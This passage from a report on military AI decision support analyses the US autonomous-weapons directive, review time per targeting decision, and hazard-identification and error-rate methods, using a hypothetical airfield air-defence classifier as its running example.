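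The first paper also says that directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. The directive's stated purpose is narrower, covering autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Much of the software that now influences decisions about whom to attack is not part of any weapon.

### Decision support and the US directive

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in their memo *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out the systems that most need attention, the decision-support systems that generate target lists and rank courses of action for commanders. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the software structures the decision before anyone is involved and produces recommendations too quickly for people to verify independently.

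In the memo's example, analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already nearby. The revised option has a larger blast radius. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

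In this story, people choose the target, ask for new options and accept or refuse the last one. The software selects and ranks the sites on the list, matches a weapon to the target and estimates civilian harm. The commander and the lawyer therefore rely on a harm estimate from the same system that made the recommendation. If that estimate is too low, they may have no other to compare it with in the minutes before the target moves, so they can use their judgement and still make the wrong decision because of an error neither could see.

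Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover such systems and to require a named individual accountable for each engagement, careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting, and readable records of how the system reached its output.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on policy at the Pentagon, argue for keeping decision-support systems separate from autonomous weapons. They divide a military operation into three stages: the decision to start it, the targeting process during it, and the use of particular weapons against particular targets. Decision-support systems are used in the second stage. "Those are not weapon systems," they write, because people then decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to operators, whose weapons may or may not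 be autonomous.

The directive's requirements give this some support. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that they include that weapons function as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow for termination. These requirements are sensible for a drone, but they would not test what matters in a ranked list, which is whether the ranking is right and whether the reader can tell when it is wrong.

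Horowitz helped to produce the directive, so he has some stake in its boundaries, but he does not regard decision support as safe. Schneider sums up their conversation as saying that generals who over-trust their dashboards are more dangerous than killer drones. The two sides broadly agree about the danger but disagree about which document should deal with it. Keeping decision support out of the weapons directive is reasonable if other rules cover it. Congress ordered a framework for assessing military AI models in its defence act for fiscal year 2026, but the framework was still unfinished at the time of the memo. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are right that there is a gap until something like it is in force.

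### The 2026 dispute over definitions

These arguments became urgent on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In his letter, Gallego asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgement. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

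In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for widening the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs a fleet of drones. They say the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, which is selecting and engaging targets, and that people wrongly read it as covering only the drone or missile. Such software will soon perform that function without an operator.

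Their argument is sound for software that gives the orders. It does not close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, because the proposed definition still applies only where no operator intervenes further, which excludes a list that a commander approves. Elsewhere, the same analysis would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is too broad, since it could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

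Just Security takes a middle position. It favours keeping the directive's categories but clarifying how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit.

The same terms have caused problems outside the Pentagon. The Council on Foreign Relations article attributes part of the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to different meanings of "fully autonomous weapons" and "autonomous weapon systems". OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that OpenAI planned to enforce this by running its models only in data centres, because it reasoned that a weapon making its own decisions in real time must carry the model on board. Whether or not this keeps the models out of autonomous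 drones, it does not limit decision support, which can run in a data centre. At the United Nations, a group of government experts adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) presents the adoption as a possible case of consensus without agreement.

The outcome will affect which approvals a system needs before a unit can use it, but it will not change the hazards. A planner should therefore write down who or what does the ranking, whichever of these definitions is used.

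### Working out the time per decision

The average time a person has for each decision follows from how fast decisions arrive and how many people share them:

time per decision = number of reviewers × share of their time spent reviewing ÷ decisions per hour

Suppose a headquarters receives 120 recommendations an hour and has four reviewers, who spend three-quarters of their time reviewing. Each recommendation then gets 4 × 0.75 ÷ 120 of an hour, or 90 seconds, of reviewer time. If two reviewers must look at each one, each look lasts 45 seconds. If a software update then doubles the flow of recommendations, each look would last about 22 seconds. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a rule requiring careful review of every target at every stage, which would have to fit within the time available. Without more reviewers or fewer targets, the rule could leave people approving entries they have barely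 read.

The result is an average that assumes steady work. Recommendations often arrive in bursts, which leave less time for each one. Events also set deadlines for many decisions, even when there are few decisions to make. The planner should work out both time limits and use the shorter.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, shows how easily this arithmetic can mislead. Defense One (2026), citing fact sheets and other statements by US military units, reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, 28 February. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same number for the first 24 hours at a briefing on 2 March (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*).

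Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve this tempo. Central Command used a targeting system called Maven Smart System while running the campaign, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Dividing the day's 86,400 seconds evenly among 1,000 targets would give about 86 seconds for each.

That figure is the average interval between strikes. It would be the review time only if one person, working around the clock, had examined every target that day. Fifty reviewers each working a 12-hour shift could have spent 36 minutes on each target. More importantly, much of the work came earlier. Caine called the operation the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning for these targets, and said that strikes had neutralised hundreds of pre-planned ones. If 20 people had spent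 60 eight-hour days preparing 1,000 targets, each target would have had more than nine hours of attention. These staffing numbers are invented to illustrate how much the time per target depends on staffing and preparation as well as the strike rate.

Even a strike planned in advance involves at least two decisions. Someone approves the target, perhaps months ahead, and someone then has to confirm, shortly before the strike, that the target is still there and that its surroundings have not changed. A fixed radar site may need only a brief check, but a building whose occupants have moved out has to be reassessed. The tempo of the strikes reduces the time for this second decision. Caine did not say in his opening remarks how many of the first day's 1,000 targets were pre-planned, so we cannot tell from the public figures how long anyone had to confirm a target.

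Later figures suggest that the campaign slowed, though not necessarily that it became more careful. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for the first 13 days gives about 6,000 targets, or some 420 a day after the first day. A CENTCOM sheet of 6 April gives more than 13,000, or a little under 300 a day since the earlier sheet. But review time per target could also have fallen, because targets found during a campaign don't have months of preparation behind them.

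### The airfield post

At the airfield, the time the operator has to decide depends on the aircraft and is much shorter than the average interval between tracks. About 620 tracks a month is one every 70 minutes, which would give the operator over an hour for each aircraft even if the classifier labelled every one hostile.

Suppose the radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying straight at the airfield at 250 metres a second, and the post must launch before the aircraft comes within 20 kilometres. The aircraft covers those 40 kilometres in 160 seconds. The classifier takes the first 20 seconds to build up a track, and the launcher takes the last 20 to prepare and fire. The operator has the 120 seconds in between.

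In 120 seconds, the operator can study the radar picture (15 seconds), check the flight schedule (30 seconds) and try to contact the aircraft by radio (60 seconds). All three take 105 seconds, so they just fit. If two aircraft arrive together and both are labeled hostile, the operator has 60 seconds for each and must drop the radio call. With four, the operator has 30 seconds for each, enough only for the radar picture, which is the check that overlaps most with the classifier's own information.

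Before any aircraft appears, air-defence commanders also set a weapons control status. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, describes the three statuses. "Weapons hold" allows firing only in self-defence or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only at aircraft positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. The post works under weapons tight, and no missile launches if the operator does nothing.

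| Sub-decision | Who makes it | Information they have | Who can reverse it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weapons control status | Post commander | Threat reports, flight schedule | Post commander or higher headquarters | Any time before launch |
| Detect an aircraft | Radar software (written rules) | Radar returns | For a missed aircraft, nobody, unless someone reports it another way | No set time |
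| Classify it as hostile | Classifier (learned) | Speed, height, route, identification reply | Operator | 120 seconds after the label appears |
| Classify it as friendly | Classifier (learned) | Speed, height, route, identification reply | Nobody, because no one reviews this label | No set time |
| Rank the hostile labels | Display software (written rules, nearest first) | Distance of each labelled aircraft | Operator, by choosing another aircraft | Within the same 120 seconds |
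| Recommend engagement | Display software (written rules, for every hostile label) | The label alone | Operator, by rejecting it | Within the same 120 seconds |
| Approve engagement | Operator | Label and radar picture; flight schedule and radio if time allows | Operator or post commander | Up to launch, 20 seconds after approval |
| Act (launch) | Launcher (written rules) | Operator's approval, aircraft's position | Operator, by ordering the missile to self-destruct | 15 seconds after launch |
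| Stop the missile | Operator | Radar picture, any late radio reply | Nobody | Final once ordered |

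## Identifying the hazards of a shared decision

Once planners have written down the sub-decisions, they can start step one and list what could go wrong. The U.S. Army's tools for this step include experience, expert advice, regulations, accident data and after-action reviews, all of which depend on someone having done something similar before. But when a post receives a new classifier, the operators have never worked with it, the regulations predate it, and any accident data come from other software.

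Safety engineers accept some conventional software as "proven in use" because it has a good record with other users. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), who built a learned system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, regard it as an open question whether this approach works for AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* sets out the evidence required. Someone has to document the conditions of use, including how people work with the software. The record has to show a low enough rate of dangerous failures, backed by a reporting system that would have caught them. Analysis and tests also have to show that any differences between the old conditions and the new ones will not introduce dangerous faults. This last requirement looks like the hardest to meet for a system with no readable rules.

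Testing identifies only some of the hazards. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that engineers traditionally check software against a specification of what it should do in particular situations. For an AI system, the specification is often only implicit, and no practical dataset covers every possible event. A test therefore measures the error rate on the cases it includes but doesn't identify the cases it leaves out. Planners have to find those by examining how the decision is made, using lists others have compiled, and asking what an enemy would try.

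### Drawing the two decision loops

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, offer a way to do the first of these. "Left shifting" is engineers' jargon for moving work to an earlier stage of a project, in this case to before there are any accidents to learn from. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the work as a diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine.
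2. Mark every point at which something passes from one lane to the other.
3. Go through a general list of failure types for each of these exchanges.
4. Rewrite each general failure in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The diagram shows one decision loop for the person and another for the machine, an idea that Larwood and colleagues take from earlier work by LaMonica and others. Both loops have the same four stages (observe, orient, decide and act) but may run at very different speeds. At the airfield, the classifier observes a track, works out its features, decides on a label and displays it. The operator observes the label, compares it with the radar picture and flight schedule, decides whether to believe it, and confirms or rejects it. The exchange to examine is shown by the arrow from the classifier's display to the operator's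 "observe" stage.

Larwood and colleagues provide six questions about the machine's output for exchanges in which the machine informs the person. This report adds the airfield versions in the right-hand column.

| Property | General question | At the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response to an input from given conditions? | How often is the label right for transport aircraft, and how often for helicopters? |
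| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern? | Do most of the wrong hostile labels fall on one allied squadron? |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same response? | Does a recorded track get the same label every time someone replays it? |
| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? | Can a slight change in height turn "friendly" into "hostile"? |
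| Uncertainty | How does the system handle inputs of differing reliability and report its own confidence? | Does a weak radar return lower the score behind the label? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at and just beyond the edge of the design conditions? | What label does an aircraft get if it is faster than any in the training data? |

A model's accuracy does not show whether its errors are biased in one direction. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) gives results from a Naval Postgraduate School thesis in which a student trained models to predict whether a ship's laser would defeat a swarm of drones. When the laser fired at the nearest drone first, one model correctly predicted the outcome of 27 of 35 simulated fights, an accuracy of 77 per cent. In the other eight, it predicted a defeat but the ship won. A commander who knew only the accuracy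 would not know that the model's errors all made this tactic look worse than it was.

The method also includes the question of whether the person intends to use the output as its designer meant. The possible answers are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Treating a hostile label as a reason to check the aircraft is use, accepting the label in place of that check is misuse, and dismissing labels unread is disuse. Larwood and colleagues do not define abuse, but it could cover a commander who deliberately uses the classifier for something it was never built for, such as deciding which aircraft may land.

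### The air traffic example

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary airport. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller missed an opportunity to land it sooner. British accident investigators found that the controller "was faced with a complex and high workload scenario".

The imaginary airport has software that recommends changes to the runway schedule to reduce knock-on delays. A pilot asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the software each assess the traffic and work out where the aircraft fits in the landing sequence. The controller can then accept the software's recommendation or keep to their own plan.

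The analysts examine the exchange in which the software recommends a new sequence and the controller reads it. They list three possible failures: the sequence might keep changing, the controller might not understand it, or the controller might take too long to understand it.

The analysts then trace what happens if the controller cannot make sense of the recommendation. The controller still has to choose between the recommendation and their own judgement, and has lost time that the software was supposed to save. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the software (disuse) or accept its recommendations without understanding them (misuse). Tracing backwards, the analysts find two possible causes of the confusion, which are data from the edge of the operating envelope and a sequence that shifts whenever the inputs change slightly.

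This part of the example is the most useful because it shows one technical fault leading to two opposite human errors. A planner who had considered only over-reliance would have missed the opposite error. Tracing a fault through the system can also show where it grows or shrinks. If a label flickers between "friendly" and "hostile", a display that waits for several consistent readings will hide the flicker, while a second unstable component could make it worse.

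The example illustrates the method but does not test it on a working system, so it provides no evidence of how many real hazards a team would find or whether two teams would find the same ones. The published table of failures leaves several exchanges blank. The paper concentrates on steps two to four and offers no fixed procedure for the tracing in step five. Two of the three failures in the example concern how long a recommendation takes to understand, which none of the six questions covers. Larwood and colleagues expect analysts to add questions of their own and to keep using established methods from human factors and system safety.

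The airfield example shows another weakness. The method examines exchanges, but the operator does not have to do anything when the classifier labels an aircraft friendly. A planner could easily draw no arrow for this case, and would then have no exchange to question.

### Looking for unsafe actions instead of broken parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is better at finding omissions of this kind. It treats safety as a problem of control, whereas failure mode and effects analysis starts from broken components. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each part of the activity and what feedback each controller receives. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 paper on machine learning, counts training, human oversight and government regulation among the possible controllers. The airfield's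 diagram would therefore include the headquarters that approves software updates as well as the operator.

Next, the analysts look for ways each control action could be unsafe. Someone could fail to take the action when it was needed, or take it when it was dangerous. They could take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it for too long. Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen.

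At the airfield, the action "approve engagement" could be hazardous in several ways. The operator could approve when the aircraft is friendly, which is the hazard the planners started with. The operator could also fail to approve when the aircraft is hostile, perhaps because the classifier has labelled it friendly and it never appears in the queue. An approval could come too early, before the pilot has had time to answer the radio, or too late, once the aircraft is within 20 kilometres. It could also stay in force too long. If the pilot's reply arrives 15 seconds into the launcher's 20-second preparation, the operator has five seconds to cancel.

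That launch can go ahead without any equipment failing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, a 2025 paper, makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component operates properly. It adds that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to deal with when people and AI work at different speeds.

The method seems to transfer to learned systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to three cases, ranging from a simple statistical model to one that generates text, and found that the main steps needed only a few adaptations.

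*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, April 2026) is a fuller application to people working alongside a machine. It analyses MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Staff cannot hold these patients in position because of the radiation. Heat sensors track the patient's posture, software plans how the robot's arms should move, and a radiographer approves the plan.

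The researchers divided the session into eight stages and listed the unsafe actions that the radiographer or the patient could take at each. A radiographer might accept a posture before the patient was still, approve a movement without reviewing its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray too soon. A patient might move unexpectedly or not mention discomfort. Seven further errors, including trusting the automation too much, could occur at any stage. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or misreading what the robot was doing.

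For technical faults, the team used a separate method with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. If the software misjudged a patient's posture, analysts would record it under "value". But that guide word does not prompt them to ask whether the software misjudges some body shapes more often than others, as the bias question from Larwood and colleagues would. MammoBot is also a research prototype, and although Stefanakos and colleagues call it embodied AI, they describe its learned parts only briefly. Their study is therefore better evidence about finding hazards in human actions than in a learned system's behaviour.

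A drawing of the controls can also show that two safeguards depend on the same thing. In the hydrogen system that Flehmig and colleagues designed, an emergency shutdown operates independently of the forecasting software, but both use the same sensor readings. If the sensors read too low, the forecast could be wrong and the shutdown could come late. At the airfield, the classifier and the operator's radar picture both rely on the same radar.

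### Two lists from the US Navy

Planners can start from existing lists of risks. The longest is from CNA (formerly the Center for Naval Analyses), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) reviewed hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and turned the risks they found into 565 questions. They sorted the questions into 13 groups, including legal accountability, the degree of autonomy, command and control, human-machine teaming, training, and the adequacy of testing.

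The list is meant for officials buying a system, who can turn each question into a testable contract requirement, and for commanders, who can use the questions as a checklist before an operation. The first use is more realistic, because the full list would take almost nine and a half hours at one minute per question. A commander would need a much shorter version. Some groups of questions would be worth keeping in any version, such as the one on mission duration and geographic extent, which covers whether a mission could last so long or range so far that the original risk assessment no longer applies.

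*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives a shorter list of failures for software that helps people decide whether to fire. The list is based on published research, workshops and discussions with experts, and has three groups. The system can make a poor recommendation because its outputs are biased, skewed or uncertain. The people using it can trust it too much or too little, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors of their own. An adversary can jam the system, take control of it, corrupt its outputs or steal information from it.

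The list also includes root causes of these failures, grouped by when they arise. Causes before deployment include mislabelled training data, missing or rare scenarios, and poor validation methods. Later causes include errors in operational data and situations too complex for the system. Johnson and colleagues warn that these causes may be difficult to detect, predict and prevent, so a planner at an airfield should not expect to find all of them from the console.

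Five students at the school applied similar categories to air and missile defence, in the closest published work to the airfield example. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) divides an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed, and lists safety concerns for each part. One of the nine concerns under sensing is mistaking a friendly aircraft for a threat, which the students attribute to programming errors, errors in the operator's interaction with the system, or an attack by an adversary.

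"Programming" is a misleading heading for a learned system's mistakes, because developers can write correct code and still train the classifier on the wrong flights. But the students' scenarios cover a good range. In one, operators distrust the software and respond to a ballistic missile in their own way. In another, two AI systems at different levels of command give contradictory advice about defending a base.

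### Deception by an enemy

The U.S. Army's checklist already covers deception under "enemy", which includes anything an enemy could do to defeat or spoil an operation. A learned system gives the enemy more ways to do so.

Cruz and colleagues describe an attack that needs no access to the software. An enemy repeatedly sends a small swarm of harmless drones towards a defended position, and the system learns to treat such swarms as harmless. The enemy then sends a similar swarm that is armed. This works directly only if the system keeps learning while in use. The airfield's classifier does not, so harmless flights would not change its labels. The flights could still influence the operators, who would get used to seeing the drones, and the next version of the classifier, if developers train it on recordings from the airfield.

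A hostile aircraft could get a friendly label, which nobody reviews, simply by imitating a friendly transport's height, speed, usual route and identification reply. Enemies can also look for small changes to an input that produce a large change in the output. Larwood and colleagues note that such weaknesses may be unavoidable in modern AI systems.

An enemy can also try to make the post fire on its own side by jamming the identification signal, one of the features that distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. If the jamming also blocked the radio, the operator would lose one of the main ways to catch the mistake.

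Some tactics would mislead the software even if the enemy knew nothing about it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a decision-support system rewarded in training for following existing doctrine. It may perform poorly against irregular tactics, because these are hard to anticipate in training data.

Deception differs from other hazards because the enemy chooses the conditions. An enemy who discovers that a certain approach route produces a friendly label will use it again, and at every airfield with the same software, whereas fog does not become more frequent because a classifier handles it badly. A long period without deception is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can resist it.

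### Choosing between the methods

The estimates of effort below are rough judgements based on what each method requires people to do.

| Method | Effort | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired decision loops | A day or two for a few people who know the system | Ways in which the machine's output can mislead its user | Outputs that nobody reviews, failures of management, most deception |
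| STPA | Several workshops with operators, engineers and commanders | Bad timing, missing actions, safeguards that share a weakness | Patterns in a learned system's errors |
| CNA checklist | More than nine hours in full, less once someone has shortened it | Gaps in testing, training, records and legal responsibility | Hazards particular to one site, and technology newer than 2021 |
| Naval Postgraduate School list | An hour or two | Faults in data, problems of trust, enemy attack | The order in which failures occur and how they combine |

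A small post could not do all of this and would not need to. *AI Safety* (Lewis 2019), an earlier CNA paper, separates the risks of AI technology in general, such as bias and tampering, from those that depend on the military mission. The Navy would need help from industry and universities with the general risks, but could study the mission risks through its own experiments. Similarly, a headquarters could work with the developer to run STPA once for all ten airfields that use the classifier. Each post could then spend a day on the paired loops, looking for local differences such as an unusual approach route or flights that often run late.

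If a post has time for only one method, the Naval Postgraduate School list is probably the best choice. It is short, was written for weapons decisions, and is the only one of the four methods with a separate group for enemy attack.

### The airfield's list of hazards

Repeatedly asking why, as the Army advises, splits the original hazard, in which the operator confirms a wrong hostile label, into several hazards with different sources. The methods above also add hazards to the list in which a hostile aircraft gets through.

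| | Source | Mechanism | Outcome | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training data lack a friendly aircraft type or route | The classifier labels the aircraft hostile and the operator confirms | The post shoots down a friendly aircraft | Robustness question |
| 2 | A software update changes the classifier | A familiar friendly flight gets a hostile label, and the operator trusts it because of the old version's record | The post shoots down a friendly aircraft, and other airfields with the update may do the same | STPA, with headquarters in the drawing |
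| 3 | Enemy jamming blocks the identification signal and the radio | The classifier gets no identification reply and labels a friendly aircraft hostile; the operator hears no answer and confirms | The post shoots down a friendly aircraft | Enemy attack, in the Naval Postgraduate School list |
| 4 | Four aircraft with hostile labels arrive together | With 30 seconds for each, the operator looks only at the radar picture and confirms a wrong label | The post shoots down a friendly aircraft | STPA, under timing |
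| 5 | Hostile labels have been correct for months | The operator confirms a wrong one without checking | The post shoots down a friendly aircraft | Misuse |
| 6 | Many recent hostile labels have been false alarms | The operator rejects a correct one without checking | A hostile aircraft attacks the airfield | Disuse |
| 7 | A hostile aircraft imitates friendly traffic | The classifier labels it friendly, so nobody reviews it | A hostile aircraft attacks the airfield | STPA, under missing actions |
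| 8 | A friendly and a hostile aircraft cross on the radar | The radar software swaps their tracks, and an approval meant for the hostile aircraft passes to the friendly one | The post shoots down a friendly aircraft | STPA, under feedback |

Some of these hazards can occur together. If an enemy jams the radio as four friendly aircraft return, the operator has 30 seconds for each aircraft and could not reach the pilots even with more time. Planners should record that combination too, because someone who assesses hazards 3 and 4 separately may assume in each case that the other safeguard still works.

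## Estimating how often the learned system will be wrong

In step two, planners estimate how likely each hazard is. Five of the eight hazards on the airfield's list involve the classifier labelling a friendly aircraft hostile, so planners need to know how often it does that. The classifier is new and has no accident data, but the post tested it for two weeks with its display switched off while staff compared each label with flight records. It labelled 300 friendly tracks, all correctly.

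### What 300 correct labels rule out

A record with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. It only makes some error rates hard to believe.

Let p be the chance that the classifier labels a friendly track hostile. The chance that it gets one track right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent tracks right is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5 per cent, 300 correct labels in a row would happen about once in five million tests, so planners can dismiss that value. If p were 0.1 per cent, the same run would happen in 74 per cent of tests, so they cannot dismiss that one. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent, and they call the value of p at that point the 95 per cent upper limit:

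(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 300 tracks, the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. About 600 friendly tracks appear in a month, so at that rate the classifier could wrongly label 6 of them hostile. Even if it correctly labels all 20 hostile tracks that appear in the same month, 6 of its 26 hostile labels would be wrong, or nearly one in four. Operators review only the hostile labels, so a classifier that labels 99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly could seem much less accurate to them.

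A longer clean record lowers the limit, but slowly.

| Friendly tracks with no error | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong hostile labels a month at that limit | Time to collect the tracks at one airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6 | 2 weeks |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 1.2 | 2.5 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 5 months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0006 | More than 400 years |

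The U.S. Army's anchors for "frequent" and "likely" are one in 500 and one in 1,000. These are rates of harmful events, and a wrong label causes harm only if the operator confirms it, so the classifier's error rate is a ceiling on the rate of harm from wrong labels. After two weeks of perfect results, that ceiling is still five times the "frequent" anchor. The last row matters because the US standard for designing safe military equipment, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), generally reserves "improbable" for chances below one in a million, which no airfield could demonstrate by counting tracks.

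If the classifier makes one mistake during the test, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ruling out an error rate of one in 500 takes roughly 2,400 tracks instead of 1,500. Staff who discard the earlier tracks and restart the count after a mistake will report a limit that is too low.

The 95 per cent means that a classifier with an error rate of 1 per cent would pass this test by luck about one time in 20, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Suppose a developer trains and tests 20 versions, each with that error rate, and submits one that passes. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two in three. A pass is therefore convincing only if the developer chose the version before seeing its test results.

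There is much less evidence about the opposite error, labelling a hostile aircraft as friendly. The classifier processes only 20 hostile tracks a month. If it labels all 20 correctly, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 14 per cent, or almost three misses a month. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 15 months without a miss. Someone would also have to establish what each aircraft was, because in normal service nobody reviews friendly labels, so a miss might never be counted.

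### When the limit does not hold

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions in which the post will use the classifier, and that the classifier does not change. Any of these assumptions may be false at an airfield.

Suppose the 300 tracks came from 30 aircraft that each flew the same route ten times. If the classifier labels an aircraft correctly on one flight, it will probably do so on the other nine, so those flights add little evidence. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Staff should therefore count the different aircraft, routes and kinds of weather in the test as well as the tracks.

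The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams that they can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, partly because small changes in the input can change the outputs, and the outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways. This makes it hard to generalise from any particular test. The guidebook defines two qualities the data need. Representativeness is how closely the data match the mix of cases in the intended mission, including how features and labels go together. Coverage is whether the data contain enough examples, with enough variety, of every case the system has to handle.

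A test can have one of these qualities without the other. If 5 per cent of the airfield's friendly traffic is helicopters, a representative test of 300 tracks contains 15 of them. Even if the classifier labels all 15 correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for helicopters is 18 per cent. If an exercise then brings 300 helicopter flights in a month, the classifier could label 54 of them hostile without contradicting the test result. The overall limit of 1 per cent no longer holds because the mix of traffic has changed.

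For an aircraft type that never appeared in the test, n is zero. The chance of a clean record is then 1 whatever the error rate, so the test puts no upper limit on that rate. Similarly, miles driven on dry roads could not show how Waymo's cars would handle a flood.

Adding helicopters to the test would improve its coverage but make the mix less representative. The post would then need to report the error rate for each type and combine the rates, weighted by the traffic it expects. This is more work, but it lets planners recalculate the overall rate when the traffic changes.

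Most tests overestimate how well a system will perform in service. Kroll and Berzins make the stronger claim that performance in real use is "necessarily lower" than test estimates, because any dataset is a limited picture of the world. That is a little too strong, since a tester can fill a test with difficult cases and get a worse result than the system will achieve in service. Kroll and Berzins list the size of the drop, and whether anyone can bound it, among the questions to answer in a safety assessment. The size depends on how conditions in service differ from those in the test, so planners cannot correct for it by taking a standard percentage off every test result.

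Berzins (2021), in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, points out that risk analysis almost always assumes that the probability of a harmful event stays constant. This assumption does not suit a navy, because hostile action is much more likely in war than in peace. The project found no method of risk analysis that allowed for the change. At the airfield, a peacetime test would consist mostly of friendly aircraft that fly their planned routes and answer the identification signal. In wartime, more of them will come home late, off course or with damaged equipment. A wrong label is most likely on these flights, which the test is least likely to have included.

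Finally, the system has to stay the same. Strictly, an update resets the count to zero, because the earlier trials tested different software. (Step five covers how much of the old evidence still counts after an update.) If the developer updates the classifier every three months, one airfield will collect at most 1,800 friendly tracks on each version, so it can never get the limit below one in 600.

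Pooling the records of all ten airfields would give 6,000 friendly tracks a month, enough to reach 3,000 in about 15 days. This is worth doing, but a pooled limit applies to the average airfield. One airfield with an unusual approach route could have a far higher error rate than the other nine.

Developers can produce even more tracks by simulation. If the classifier made no errors on 100,000 simulated tracks, the upper limit on its error rate would be three in 100,000, but only for simulated tracks. To judge how closely the simulated tracks resemble real traffic, the post would need to know how the developer made them and what data the classifier learned from. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, traditional contracts may not give the government access to that information, so buyers need to ask for it before they sign.

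### Software without a failure probability

The *System Safety* standard (MIL-STD-882E) is for the engineers and contractors who develop equipment, whereas the U.S. Army's risk manual is for units carrying out missions. For most hazards, the standard uses a matrix of severity and probability much like the Army's, but for software, the engineers do not estimate a probability of failure. According to the standard, that probability is "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function, and historical data cannot supply it because most software is specific to one application.

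Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible mishap with the amount of control the software has to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines how thoroughly the developer has to analyse and test the software (the level of rigour). The table below gives the five categories of control and the index for each when the outcome could be catastrophic.

| Category | What the software does | Index for a catastrophic outcome |
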